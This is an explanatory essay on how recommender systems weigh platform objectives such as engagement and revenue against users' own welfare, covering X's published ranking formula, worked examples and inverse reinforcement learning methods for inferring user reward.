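# Inferring User Reward Versus Platform Objectives in Recommender Systems

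## What can a recommender be built to maximise, and for whom?

A recommender system is software that selects the few items a particular person sees next from a stock too large for anyone to look through. Recommenders fill the feeds on YouTube and Instagram, order the products in an Amazon search and choose the next song in a music app. The stock varies by service. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) distinguishes news sites, which can recommend their own articles, from music services, which draw on publishers' catalogues, and from social networks, where users post what they like without prior review.

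A recommender ranks items by a number, and somebody has to decide what that number represents. It could represent something the company wants, such as time spent watching or money spent buying, or it could represent how good the item is for the person who sees it. Nobody can observe the second directly. A platform can log that a person watched a video to the end, but not whether they were glad of it an hour later. A designer who wants to serve users therefore has to infer what is good for them from the behaviour the platform logs. A designer who doesn't can simply maximise that behaviour, though the two products may look very similar from outside.

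### How a feed gets its order

Large platforms hold so many items that they recommend in two stages. The first retrieves a manageable set of candidates, and the second scores and sorts them. Outsiders normally have no access to either stage (*Agentic AI*, 2026). X, formerly Twitter, is a partial exception because it publishes code for its "For You" feed. The version released in May lays out each step (X, 2026).

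When a user opens the feed, the system looks up what they have recently liked, replied to and shared, and whom they follow. It collects recent posts from those accounts. To find posts from strangers, one model condenses the user's history into a list of numbers, another condenses every post into a list of the same kind, and the system keeps the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, stale posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from an account the user has blocked or muted. What remains goes to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which estimates the probability of fifteen different actions for each post. Most of these are friendly: liking, replying, reposting, clicking, following the author, or "dwelling", which means pausing on the post while scrolling. Four are hostile: tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.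 The score is a weighted sum,

score = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ),

in which friendly actions have positive weights and hostile ones negative weights. After marking down authors who turn up repeatedly and adjusting the scores of posts from strangers, the system sorts the list and shows the top of it.

The probabilities in this formula are forecasts that engineers can check against what the user does, such as whether they reply. *Bridging Systems* (2023) uses the term "value model" for the rule that turns these predictions into a score. The weights in that rule reflect somebody's values rather than forecasting anything. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, according to which X in August 2026 gave a like 0.5 points, a repost about 1, a follow about 4, a reply about 5 and a share by copied link about 20.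 Only the ratios matter, because doubling every weight would leave the order of posts unchanged. With these weights, raising the chance of a reply by one percentage point lifts a post's score as much as raising the chance of a like by ten. Engineers could use data to test whether a reply or a like better predicts that a user will come back tomorrow, or that the user enjoyed the post, but someone must first decide which of those outcomes the weights are for.

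Platforms also revise their weights often. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December, compared with 0.708 for a like. These figures are one user's reading of successive code releases, so they may not be exact. The list of actions changes too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed that the formula Twitter published in 2023 appeared to leave out dwelling. It approved of the omission on the grounds that people can't help staring at trashy posts they would never share. The 2026 list includes dwelling, though the list alone does not give its weight.

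The reliance on behaviour long predates this code. YouTube's early recommender relied on click-through, the share of people who click an item when they see it. Platforms later converged on dwell time, completion, shares and comments. Researchers call these traces *implicit feedback*, and call ratings and survey answers *explicit feedback*. By 2008, according to *Agentic AI*, researchers had argued that implicit feedback is far more plentiful than ratings, does not depend on how each person reads a rating scale, and reflects what people do rather than what they say. The last point is an advantage only if what people do is a better guide to what they want than what they say.

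### One feed, two decision problems

A weighted sum scores each item separately, but what a person sees at noon may affect whether they return at night. To handle sequences of recommendations, researchers use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an *agent* takes actions, receives a numerical *reward* after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time.

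The standard formal description of such a situation is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states (how things stand now), a set of actions, a rule that gives the chance of each next state, and a reward function r(s, a) that assigns a number to taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the present state already contains everything in the past that bears on what comes next. A *policy*, π(a | s), is the agent's way of choosing: the probability of each action in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

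r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value.

Researchers usually treat the recommender as the agent, which makes everything outside the algorithm its environment. The survey *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems* (2021) explicitly places users there. In *PrefRec* (2022), for example, the state holds facts about a user, such as age, gender and how often they like and repost, and the action is the choice of item to show. Designers typically build the reward from clicks, likes and other observable engagement, according to *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). This is *system-centric modelling*, in which the reward belongs to the recommender and a designer either writes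 it down or has software learn it from examples of good recommending. This approach treats users as something to predict and respond to, with no goals of their own.

The same feed can also be modelled the other way round, with the user as the agent. The state is the user's history together with the item on the screen, and the actions are to watch or to skip. The recommender is part of the environment because it supplies the next item. The policy is the user's habits of choosing, and the reward is whatever the user gets out of watching. *MTRec* (2025), a method for learning users' rewards from their behaviour, starts from this *user-centric modelling*.

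Suppose the log records that a user was shown a clip and watched three minutes of it. If the recommender is the agent, those three minutes can be the reward, already measured. If the user is the agent, watching for three minutes is an action, and the reward is not recorded, so it has to be inferred from many such actions. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by recovering a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it.

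None of this determines whom the product serves. A designer can include users' welfare in the recommender's reward, if there is some way to measure it, and a company can study its users as purposeful agents in order to sell them more. In most of the work on inference, researchers hope to join the two models by first inferring what users want and then making the recommender maximise that.

### Wanting the wrong thing and misreading the right one

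People often use the word "preference" for several quantities that can differ. *Engagement* is what users visibly do on a platform, measured by clicks, viewing time, likes, replies and session length. The *platform objective* is the quantity the operator wants to increase, which may be viewing time, retention or revenue. *User value* is how good a recommendation is for the user, in that user's own considered judgement. The *inferred user reward* is the function that best explains a user's actions under a stated model of how users choose. If that model is wrong, the function can fit users' behaviour well and still be a poor account of what they value.

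A feed can fall short of user value because the platform wants something else (the *interest gap*) or because the platform, whatever it wants, misreads what is good for the user (the *inference gap*).

Most public complaints about social media concern the interest gap. A company that sells advertising earns more when people spend more time on its service, so it maximises that time. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026), a position paper, adds that making a platform's system more capable only makes it better at pursuing the platform's own reward, and that small defaults in favour of the platform's services accumulate over a long series of steps. It assumes that this reward and the user's good diverge, but how far they diverge on a given service is an empirical question.

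Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, take the other side of the problem. They grant that a firm may profit at its users' expense, then set that possibility aside and assume a platform whose only aim is its users' welfare. It can still do harm, because it relies on *revealed preference*, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. Their illustration is a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Had the bowl held salad, refilling it might have been exactly right. The host sees an empty bowl either way. (Their formal model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective one, and counts only the reflective self's judgement as the user's real preference.)

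The main reason to keep the two gaps apart is that they need different remedies. Better inference does nothing for users if the company doesn't want to act on it, and it might even hurt them, since a company that understands people accurately can exploit them more easily. If executives do decide to put users first, engineers still have to work out which of last night's three-hour sessions people regretted.

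The gaps are hard to tell apart from outside the platform. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. X was more likely to amplify posts into the For You feed if they clashed with the user's values than if they fitted them. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, thinks platforms misinterpret engagement, treating it all as a desire for more when people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry. That would be an inference gap. But a company that understood the anger and wanted the traffic could produce the same feed. The study measures how far the feed is from users' values, but not how much of that distance comes from each cause.

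### Two clips

In an invented example, a recommender must choose between two clips for the top of a feed. Clip A will hold the user for 3 minutes on average, with a 0.2 chance that the user will afterwards judge it worth the time. Clip B will hold the user for 2 minutes on average, with a 0.7 chance. The recommender will pick A if it ranks by expected viewing time, and B if it ranks by the chance that the user will judge the clip worth the time.

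Most operators would care about both minutes and judged worth, so let the score be minutes plus κ times the chance of being judged worth it. Like X's score, this is a weighted sum.

| κ | Clip A: 3 + 0.2κ | Clip B: 2 + 0.7κ | Goes on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | A |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | A |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | tie |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.8 | B |

The recommendation switches from A to B at the point where A's lead in minutes equals κ times B's lead in judged worth: 1 = 0.5κ, so κ = 2. Here κ is the number of viewing minutes the operator would give up for one certain verdict of "worth it". An operator who would give up fewer than two minutes shows A, and one who would give up more shows B. Two operators with the same data, forecasts and engineers can therefore show different items because they set κ differently, and whoever sets it decides whom the system serves.

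That is the interest gap as a single number. The inference gap arises because the 0.2 and the 0.7 have to be estimated. Suppose an operator sincerely sets κ at 4 but can estimate users' judgements only roughly, and puts A at 0.4 and B at 0.5. Clip A then scores 4.6 and clip B 4.0, so A ranks first, and κ would have to exceed 10 to change that. If the operator treats long viewing as a sign of approval, the estimates may be in the wrong order, say 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and then no positive κ ranks B first. In both cases the user gets clip A, just as they would from an operator with perfect estimates and κ at 1.

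*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) considers a version of this problem in which the platform must weight several behaviours at once. It scores each behaviour for "value-faithfulness", or how well it tracks what users value, and shows that a platform trying to serve users should not always weight behaviours by this score alone. Predictions are noisier for some behaviours than for others, so a faithful behaviour that the model predicts badly may deserve less weight than its score suggests.

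Users can also set the weights themselves, instead of the operator. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), they give each of 19 values a weight from −1 to 1, and a classifier scores how strongly each post expresses those values. A tweet that strongly expresses "Caring" might get a 6 from the classifier. For a user who sets that weight at 1, its weighted score is 6 and it goes near the top of the feed, while for a user who sets it at −1, it scores −6 and sinks to the bottom. This addresses much of the interest gap, because the company no longer chooses the weights. But if the classifier scores the tweet wrongly, neither user's feed will reflect the weights they set.

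## When does pursuing the platform's objective also serve the user?

In the two-clip example, an operator that ranks only by viewing time shows clip A, which four in five viewers will later judge a waste of three minutes. If this happens often enough, those viewers will stop opening the app, and the operator will lose viewing time. So a company that plans for the long term has a reason to give people what they value, even if it cares only about money. Most of the case for building recommenders around the platform's objective rests on this argument, which is much stronger for some businesses than for others.

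### The case for the platform's own reward

A company can measure its own objective. Netflix can count plays and cancelled subscriptions, and it can test a new ranking on a million people to see whether those numbers improve. A team that tries to maximise user value has to rely on an estimate of it. If that estimate is wrong, as it was for the operator who mistook long viewing for approval, the team may never find out.

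Users can also leave. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) cite research linking engagement and variety in what people watch to long-term satisfaction and retention. They add that higher retention should also reflect greater consumer welfare. But they don't draw conclusions about welfare from their own estimates, because recommendations can increase viewing in several ways, not all equally good for the viewer.

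The threat of cancellation gives users only partial protection. Suppose a subscriber pays $5 a month and has a 2% chance of cancelling each month. Subscribers then stay for 50 months on average and bring in $250 each. The company could promote titles that earn it an extra 50 cents per subscriber per month but that people like less. If monthly cancellations rise to 2.5%, each subscriber brings in only 5.50 / 0.025 = $220, and the company loses money by promoting those titles. If cancellations rise only to 2.1%, each brings in about $262, and the promotion pays. The break-even point is 2.2%. A company that values long-term revenue will therefore avoid promotions that drive away too many subscribers, but it has no financial reason to avoid ones that merely annoy them.

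A platform also has to keep its creators, since without musicians, sellers and video makers it would have nothing to recommend. Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, argue that a recommender that considers only users may give a few creators most of the attention. The others then leave, and users end up with less to choose from. Their system, EcoAgent, scores a recommendation as

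(1 − λ) × user utility + λ × creator uplift.

The uplift is how much better the item's creator will do if the system recommends the item now than if it doesn't. A neural network trained on creators' histories estimates both outcomes. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1, where 0 serves only users and 1 serves only creators. λ plays the same role for creators that κ played for users in the two-clip example.

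Small creators benefit most from this formula if satisfaction levels off as attention accumulates. Suppose satisfaction is the logarithm of all the attention a creator has received. One more unit of attention then adds about 0.095 for a creator who has had 10 units, and about 0.001 for one who has had 1,000. Zhan and colleagues tested EcoAgent on simulated groups of 50 users and 10 creators, in which successful creators make more content and neglected ones leave. The simulation can show how the trade-off works, but it can't predict how many creators a real platform would lose, because its designers chose how easily creators give up. The method also assumes that creators who aren't recommended don't care who was recommended instead, which seems doubtful for direct rivals.

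### Rewards written by hand

To train a reinforcement-learning recommender on the platform's objective, an engineer has to assign a number to each kind of feedback. In *Adversarial Batch Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2023) use typical values for some of the systems they compare: 0 if the shopper skips the item, 0.2 for a click and 1 for a purchase. An agent trained on these numbers will treat five clicks as equal to one purchase. Nobody has measured whether a purchase is worth five clicks to the shopper, and a purchase the shopper returns a week later still counts as 1.

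Many recommender systems reward only clicks. Chen, Yao and colleagues argue in *Generative Inverse Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Recommendation* that such rewards generalise poorly because too many shifting factors affect what interests a person. They propose learning the reward by inverse reinforcement learning instead. This method recovers the reward of whichever agent it observes, and in their version that agent is another recommender, so it infers that recommender's reward rather than the user's.

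### Learning a reward from another recommender

Chen and colleagues train two neural networks against each other. One network recommends items. The other, the *discriminator*, receives a mixture of its recommendations and an expert's and learns to tell them apart. The recommender earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its choices for the expert's. Write D for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a recommendation came from the expert, and r for the user's feedback, from 0 to 1. Apart from a small safeguard against taking the logarithm of zero, the reward is

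R = log D − log(1 − D) + r.

A recommendation with D = 0.9 has a reward of about 2.2 before user feedback is added, and one with D = 0.1 has about −2.2. A click on something the expert would probably not have shown therefore gives a reward of about −1.2, while something expert-like that the user ignores gives 2.2. The click becomes decisive only once the recommender imitates the expert so well that D stays near 0.5 and the first two terms cancel out.

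Much therefore depends on the expert. Chen and colleagues ran their main test in VirtualTB, a simulator of shoppers on the Chinese retail site Taobao. VirtualTB comes with no expert, so they trained a separate reinforcement-learning agent on the simulator's own reward and had their system imitate it. Their recommender never needed a hand-written reward, but the expert it copied had learned from a ready-made one. The recommender reached a click-through rate of about 0.64 in VirtualTB and beat four rival methods there, though it did no better than they did in two smaller simulators. The VirtualTB result is about clicks, and Chen and colleagues themselves remark that their reward is far from one that reflects users' preferences.

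Liu and colleagues use real shopping logs and do without an expert. Their agent imitates whatever system produced the logs. Roughly, the reward for showing an item in a given situation is

r = log (how often it appears in the logs / how often the new agent shows it).

Suppose a shop's old recommender promoted its own brand of kettle because the margin was high, and the kettle makes up 6% of the logged recommendations for shoppers in some situation. If the new agent shows it 2% of the time, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1, and the agent learns to show it more. If the agent shows it 12% of the time, the reward is about −0.7, and it learns to show it less. The agent settles near the old recommender's 6%. It inherits the old recommender's bias toward the kettle even though it was given no information about margins, and the engineers who train it may not know that margins ever mattered.

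Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that the quality of such logs depends on unknown earlier agents and is "uncheckable", and they limit how much their system can change in each update so that it doesn't rely too heavily on the data. On one of their two datasets, the system's top five suggestions included the item the shopper clicked 33.1% of the time, compared with 21.1% for a system that only imitated the logs. However, the next-best method scored 32.8%, and the test measures how well a system predicts the behaviour of shoppers who were using the old shop.

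Shoppers had some say in these logs, since the datasets record clicks and purchases as well as what the shop put in front of people. But someone who clicks on the kettle may have wanted it, or may have clicked because it was at the top of the page. Separating the two requires some variation in what people see that has nothing to do with their tastes. (User-centric methods, which observe the user instead of the recommender, face the same difficulty.)

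### Why engagement can miss what users care about most

Maximising engagement can serve users badly even when they always choose well. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows this in a model where users know what they like, always take the best option in front of them and never get hooked.

In each round the platform shows a user two items, and the user picks one or neither. A popular item has the same value for everybody, here set at 1. A niche item is worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users, its fans, and −1 to everyone else, which makes its average value exactly zero. Picking nothing is also worth zero. Every option then gets a random bonus or penalty, and the user takes whichever has the highest total. With the kind of randomness Besbes and colleagues assume, a user offered items worth V₁ and V₂ picks one of them with probability

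(exp V₁ + exp V₂) / (1 + exp V₁ + exp V₂),

and gets an average utility of ln(1 + exp V₁ + exp V₂).

A user shown two popular items has an 84% chance of picking one. If the platform swaps one of them for a niche item, the chance of a pick falls to 76% for ordinary users. It rises to nearly 100% for fans of niche items, but there are too few of them to make up the loss. Besbes and colleagues prove that for any discount factor below 1, if fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows anyone a niche item, so the platform never learns who the fans are.

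The fans lose a lot. If p is their share of users, a niche item is worth (1 − p)/p to each of them, or 99 if they are 1% of users. Together they could add p × (1 − p)/p = 1 − p to average utility, which is about 1 however rare they are. Engagement doesn't measure this because it counts each pick equally, whether the user was mildly pleased or delighted.

Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing one item of each type. It continues for as long as the user's choices make it at least as likely as before that the user is a fan, and otherwise switches to two popular items. Ordinary users reveal themselves quickly. They pick the niche item only 9% of the time, so they sit through 1.1 mixed rounds on average. Compared with showing only popular items, the mixed policy has these effects when fans are very rare:

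| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

For a patient platform the cost almost disappears, because one slightly worse round hardly matters over a long relationship.

However, the 53% gain goes entirely to the fans, and it is so large because the model lets a fan's enjoyment grow without limit as fans become rarer. If fans were 1% of users and a niche item were worth 10 to each of them instead of 99, the same formulas would give a patient platform a gain of only about 4%. A platform that shows several items at once can test a guess with little loss, since a user who dislikes the niche item can still take the popular one. This finding looks more robust than the size of the gain. Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations where the platform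 knew nothing about tastes in advance, as long as few enough users liked the niche type.

The model assumes that users never leave the platform permanently. If they could, and delighted fans stayed longer than mildly pleased users, the platform would have its own reason to look for those fans. The model also omits users who tire of content or have inconsistent preferences, and Besbes and colleagues leave both to future work.

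The benefit of personal recommendations also depends on how much tastes differ. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) weights individual taste by ρ and quality that everyone agrees on by 1 − ρ. In one symmetrical case, the benefit of a single public ranking, such as a bestseller list, is proportional to 1 − ρ, and that of perfect personalisation to √((1 − ρ)² + ρ²). At ρ = 0.2 these are 0.80 and about 0.82, so the public ranking does nearly as well. At ρ = 0.8 they are 0.20 and about 0.82, so a shopper with only the public ranking misses most of the possible benefit.

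### Estimates from Netflix and an online retailer

Zielnicki and colleagues estimated how Netflix's recommendations affect viewing, using 35 days of data from early 2025 on about two million Americans and some 7,000 titles. In their model, a title's appeal to a user on a given day is the sum of how well it fits that user's tastes, a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and chance. The bonus is hard to measure because Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to watch them anyway. To estimate it, they use the random variation that Netflix's system adds to its recommendations in order to learn. To check the model, they also ran a five-week experiment that randomly boosted certain categories of title in eight groups of about a million users each. The shifts in viewing that the model predicted had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

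They then simulated replacing the recommender with simpler ones. Engagement, meaning the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, would fall by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% with a list of the most popular titles, and by 4% with matrix factorisation, a standard technique that Netflix used about ten years earlier. Viewing would also become more concentrated. The sum of the squares of all titles' shares of viewing would rise by 42.5% with the popularity list and by 37.5% with matrix factorisation.

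Netflix's recommendations work mostly by reaching the right people, not by getting people to watch whatever they are shown. Zielnicki and colleagues compared the users who are recommended a title with average users who aren't, and divided the difference in how often they watch it into three parts. About 51% exists because the first group was already more likely to watch the title, and 42% because those users respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would. The remaining 7% is the effect of recommending a title to an average user. This effect is small because, although the recommendation roughly triples an average user's chance of watching, that chance starts out very low. Five of the six researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company and the sixth was a paid contractor, but the experimental check gives outsiders some reason to trust the model.

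*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users in which a better recommender increased engagement and moved plays from a few superstar titles towards a larger number of moderately popular ones. These results don't fit the most pessimistic reading of Besbes and colleagues, in which a platform that pursues engagement shows everyone the same hits. The most obscure titles remained hard to match with viewers because there is so little data on them. Fans of these titles resemble the fans in Besbes and colleagues' model, and engagement is a poor way to detect what they are missing, since a favourite film and a tolerable one both count as a play.

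Evidence on welfare itself comes from shopping, where prices help researchers estimate what people gain. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov used a large randomised experiment at an online retailer, which Zielnicki and colleagues identify as Wayfair. Some shoppers saw products in a personalised order, and others all saw the same bestseller ranking. The first group searched more and bought more. The researchers then fitted a model of how people search and used it to infer the retailer's objective from its rankings. They found that the algorithm gave some weight to profit, but that personalisation still substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to shoppers and what it costs them. They suggest that retailers may put customers first to keep them and grow.

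This is the best evidence here that a platform can pursue its own objective and still benefit its users. But the comparison is with a bestseller list, so it doesn't show whether a ranking with no weight on profit would have helped shoppers more, or by how much. Greminger (2022) gives some reason to think the difference could be small. In that study, rankings designed to maximise shoppers' welfare, transactions or revenue each improved all three compared with the existing ranking, with limited trade-offs between them.

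### Where the interests part

Netflix is a favourable case because subscribers pay the same fee whatever they watch. A marketplace that earns a higher commission on some products has a reason to rank them higher, and a shop has a similar reason to favour its own brand. In Zhan and colleagues' account of advertising auctions, the platform trades off users' satisfaction against its own revenue and the advertisers' profits in its ranking. Any of these incentives can add a term to the ranking score that is unrelated to the user.

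The threat that users will leave may not stop a platform from making recommendations that hurt some of them. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) gives conditions under which a monopolist that sells to people with different tastes will sometimes recommend its product to people who should not buy it, and extends the result to intermediaries that recommend other firms' goods. As an invented example, suppose a gadget costs $4 to make and sells for $10. Fifty of the firm's customers value it at $20 and the rest value it at $2, but customers can't tell which group they are in until they own one. If the firm recommends the gadget only to the 50, they each gain $10. But the firm can also recommend it to 62 of the others. The average value to everyone who gets the recommendation is then still just over $10, so even customers who know what the firm is doing have no reason to ignore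 it. The firm earns an extra $6 on each of the 62, and each of them loses $8.

Other businesses can also offset the benefit users get from a recommender. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* studies a platform that sorts products by how much each shopper would like them, while outside sellers let software set their prices. Ranking by the shopper's own utility may lead that software to set higher prices, especially when shoppers look through products one at a time. Cutting a price normally helps a seller partly by moving its product up the list, but personalised ranking makes that gain much smaller. Shoppers may therefore pay more even though the platform here has neither an interest gap nor an inference gap.

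Social media companies also argue that protecting users is in their own interest. Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* covers a 2026 trial in which Tennessee accuses Meta, Instagram's owner, of concealing harm to young people's mental health. The executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm opened the company's defence by testifying that its efforts to protect children also protect its profits. That may be true, but it comes from the defendant and doesn't address whether Meta concealed harm. Parents can take a child off an app in response to harm only if they know about it. If Meta did hide the harm, it weakened the pressure that is supposed to make safety profitable. The argument also depends on teenagers being able to leave when they would be better off doing so, which is much less certain for a feed that people use compulsively than for a furniture shop.

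## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a user's reward?

When researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning to users instead of recommenders, they hope to recover what people get out of watching, clicking or buying.

The earliest version, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward under which the agent always takes the best available action. People aren't that consistent. If someone watches eight cooking clips out of ten and skips the other two, this version can explain both responses only if watching and skipping are equally rewarding to that person. Most work on users therefore relies on *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which makes the weaker assumption that people take better actions more often, with odds that grow exponentially with how much better the action is.

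### From a click rate to a reward

In the user-centric model, the state s is the user's history plus the clip on the screen, and the action a is to click or to skip. Besides the reward r(s, a), the method uses two other quantities. The *soft Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the total value of taking action a now and then carrying on as usual. V(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing. They are related by

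Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, E means the average over the states that might come next, and γ is the discount factor. The assumption about behaviour is that the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all available actions. This is the *softmax* formula. The logarithm of the same sum is V(s). An action whose Q-value is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and one that is two units higher is about 7.4 times as likely.

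To recover the reward, researchers run these steps in reverse. They estimate from the logs how often users take each action in each state, work out the differences in Q that would produce those frequencies, and then subtract the part of Q that comes from the future:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ·E[V(s′)].

Suppose the user clicks 80% of the time. Clicks are then four times as common as skips, so the gap in Q between clicking and skipping is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the user looks no further ahead (γ = 0), the gap in reward is also 1.39. If the user does look ahead, some of the gap in Q may come from what happens afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the same click rate can imply very different rewards:

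| V after clicking minus V after skipping | Reward of clicking minus reward of skipping |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2.29 |
| 0 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | −0.41 |

In the last row, the user clicks 80% of the time, even though clicking is less rewarding in itself than skipping. They might be watching a dull first episode because they have heard that the second is good.

Choices reveal only the differences between Q-values. Adding the same constant to both Q-values would leave the click rate at 80%, so researchers fix the level by convention, for example by setting the reward of skipping to zero.

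When γ is zero, the reward of a click is the logarithm of the odds of clicking, so ranking clips by inferred reward gives the same order as ranking them by predicted click rate. Anything inverse reinforcement learning adds to an ordinary click predictor therefore has to come from the look-ahead or from assumptions the researchers add.

### Why users seem to choose at random

Two accounts of the user lead to the softmax formula. In the one that gives the method its name, the user maximises reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable their choices are. With a reward gap of 1.39, a user who always clicks gets 1.39 in reward and no entropy bonus. A user who clicks 80% of the time gets 1.11 in reward and 0.50 in entropy, for a total of 1.61, the highest possible. Few people vary their choices for the sake of it, but the formula can also be justified statistically, because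 it assumes as little as possible about behaviour beyond what the data show.

Economists reached the same formula by assuming that users know things the analyst doesn't, such as that they are tired or have already seen the clip on another app. The economists represent this hidden knowledge with the same random bonuses and penalties as in Besbes and colleagues' model of popular and niche items. If these follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those given by softmax. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that someone who always takes the best option will look random to an observer who sees only part of their information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the two approaches as "the same mathematical object".

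The two accounts predict the same clicks, so a log of clicks can't show which is right. But they have different implications for how the user feels after an unlikely choice. In the economists' account, the user had a good reason for the choice, while in the other it may have been a whim or a slip.

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. Travellers usually know where they want to go before they open the app, but someone who opens a feed may not have decided what they want, and what they see will influence their decision.

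### From museum visitors to news readers

*Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li and de Rijke, 2017) proposed treating the user of a search engine or recommender as the agent whose reward is unknown. Li and de Rijke tested this on records of 4,694 visits to an archaeological museum, where visitors could look up objects on eight topics. They separated adults' visits from children's and learned a reward for each group as a weighted sum of features such as the topic and the time spent. Food had the highest weight for both adults (1.36) and children (1.50). Death had a weight of 0.13 for adults and 0.65 for children, which they attributed to children's curiosity about scary things. However, only differences within a group mean much, and seven of the eight topics had higher weights for children. Death ranked sixth of the eight topics for children and seventh for adults,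 so the two groups may hardly have differed in their interest in death.

*Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure for acting on the inferred reward. The procedure infers users' reward from logs, changes the system so that rewarding states become easier to reach, lets users adjust, and repeats. The researchers tested it on 40 simulated systems, each with 64 states, of which a quarter gave the user a reward of 1 and the rest gave 0. The systems improved even when some of the logged behaviour was the opposite of what users wanted. But in systems with many connections between states, this behaviour limited the improvement, and the inferred rewards became less accurate with each round. As the system improved, users' paths grew more alike, which left fewer comparisons to learn from.

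A longer account, *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020), lists the procedure's assumptions. The first is that the system aims to give users a better experience, which rules out an interest gap. The second is that users are similar enough to share one reward. The third is that people who get value from a system have a reason to keep using it, so continued use counts as a sign of satisfaction. Kleinberg and colleagues' party host made the same inference about the potato chips.

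Chen, Li and colleagues applied the idea to recommenders in *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System* (2018). In their model, the user sees a page of items and clicks on one or none. The reward depends on past clicks, so a listener can warm to a singer after one song and get bored after many. They train two neural networks against each other. One imitates the user's clicks, and the other assigns rewards that separate real clicks from imitated ones. They also prove that, with the entropy bonus, this training is equivalent to finding the rewards that make the logged clicks most probable under the softmax formula. Users in this model don't plan ahead, but the recommender learns to maximise their inferred reward over a long series of pages.

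Chen, Li and colleagues assume that the platform's reward is the same as the user's. They couldn't run a live test, so they fitted a separate user model to 1,000 readers of Ant Financial's news service and tested their recommender on these simulated readers. With five articles on a page, the recommender gave readers an average reward of 25.36, compared with 25.15 for a version trained to get clicks, a difference well within the margin of error. With a different page size, the gap was larger, 24.05 against 22.17. All these scores come from a model that inferred readers' rewards from their clicks, so the test couldn't detect satisfaction that clicks don't show.

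### How MTRec learns a mental reward

*MTRec*, by researchers at Huawei and three universities, calls a user's private satisfaction with an item a *mental reward*. It assumes that users try to maximise their total mental reward over time, and that each reward affects later behaviour. For example, someone who feels uncomfortable after reading a news story will be less likely to click on similar ones.

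Their user-centric decision process has the same kind of states as the click example. The user responds positively or negatively, a simplification that covers clicks, viewing and other behaviour. The system adds the response to the history and shows the next item.

Older methods guess a reward, work out how a user with that reward would behave, compare this with the logs, adjust the guess and repeat. Each round requires solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem. *MTRec* builds on a quicker method, *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021). *IQ-Learn* learns the soft Q-function directly, then uses the softmax formula to get the behaviour and a subtraction to get the reward. When only logs are available, the training objective has two parts. One raises the probability of the logged actions, as training a click predictor would. The other penalises rewards in proportion to their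 square. Garg and colleagues note that this objective resembles a regularised form of *behaviour cloning*, which copies actions without inferring the reward behind them.

Garg and colleagues could check the rewards they inferred because they used simulated robots, whose true rewards were known. For a one-legged hopping robot, the inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But the demonstrations came from an expert at the task, and people scrolling through videos aren't experts at getting what they want.

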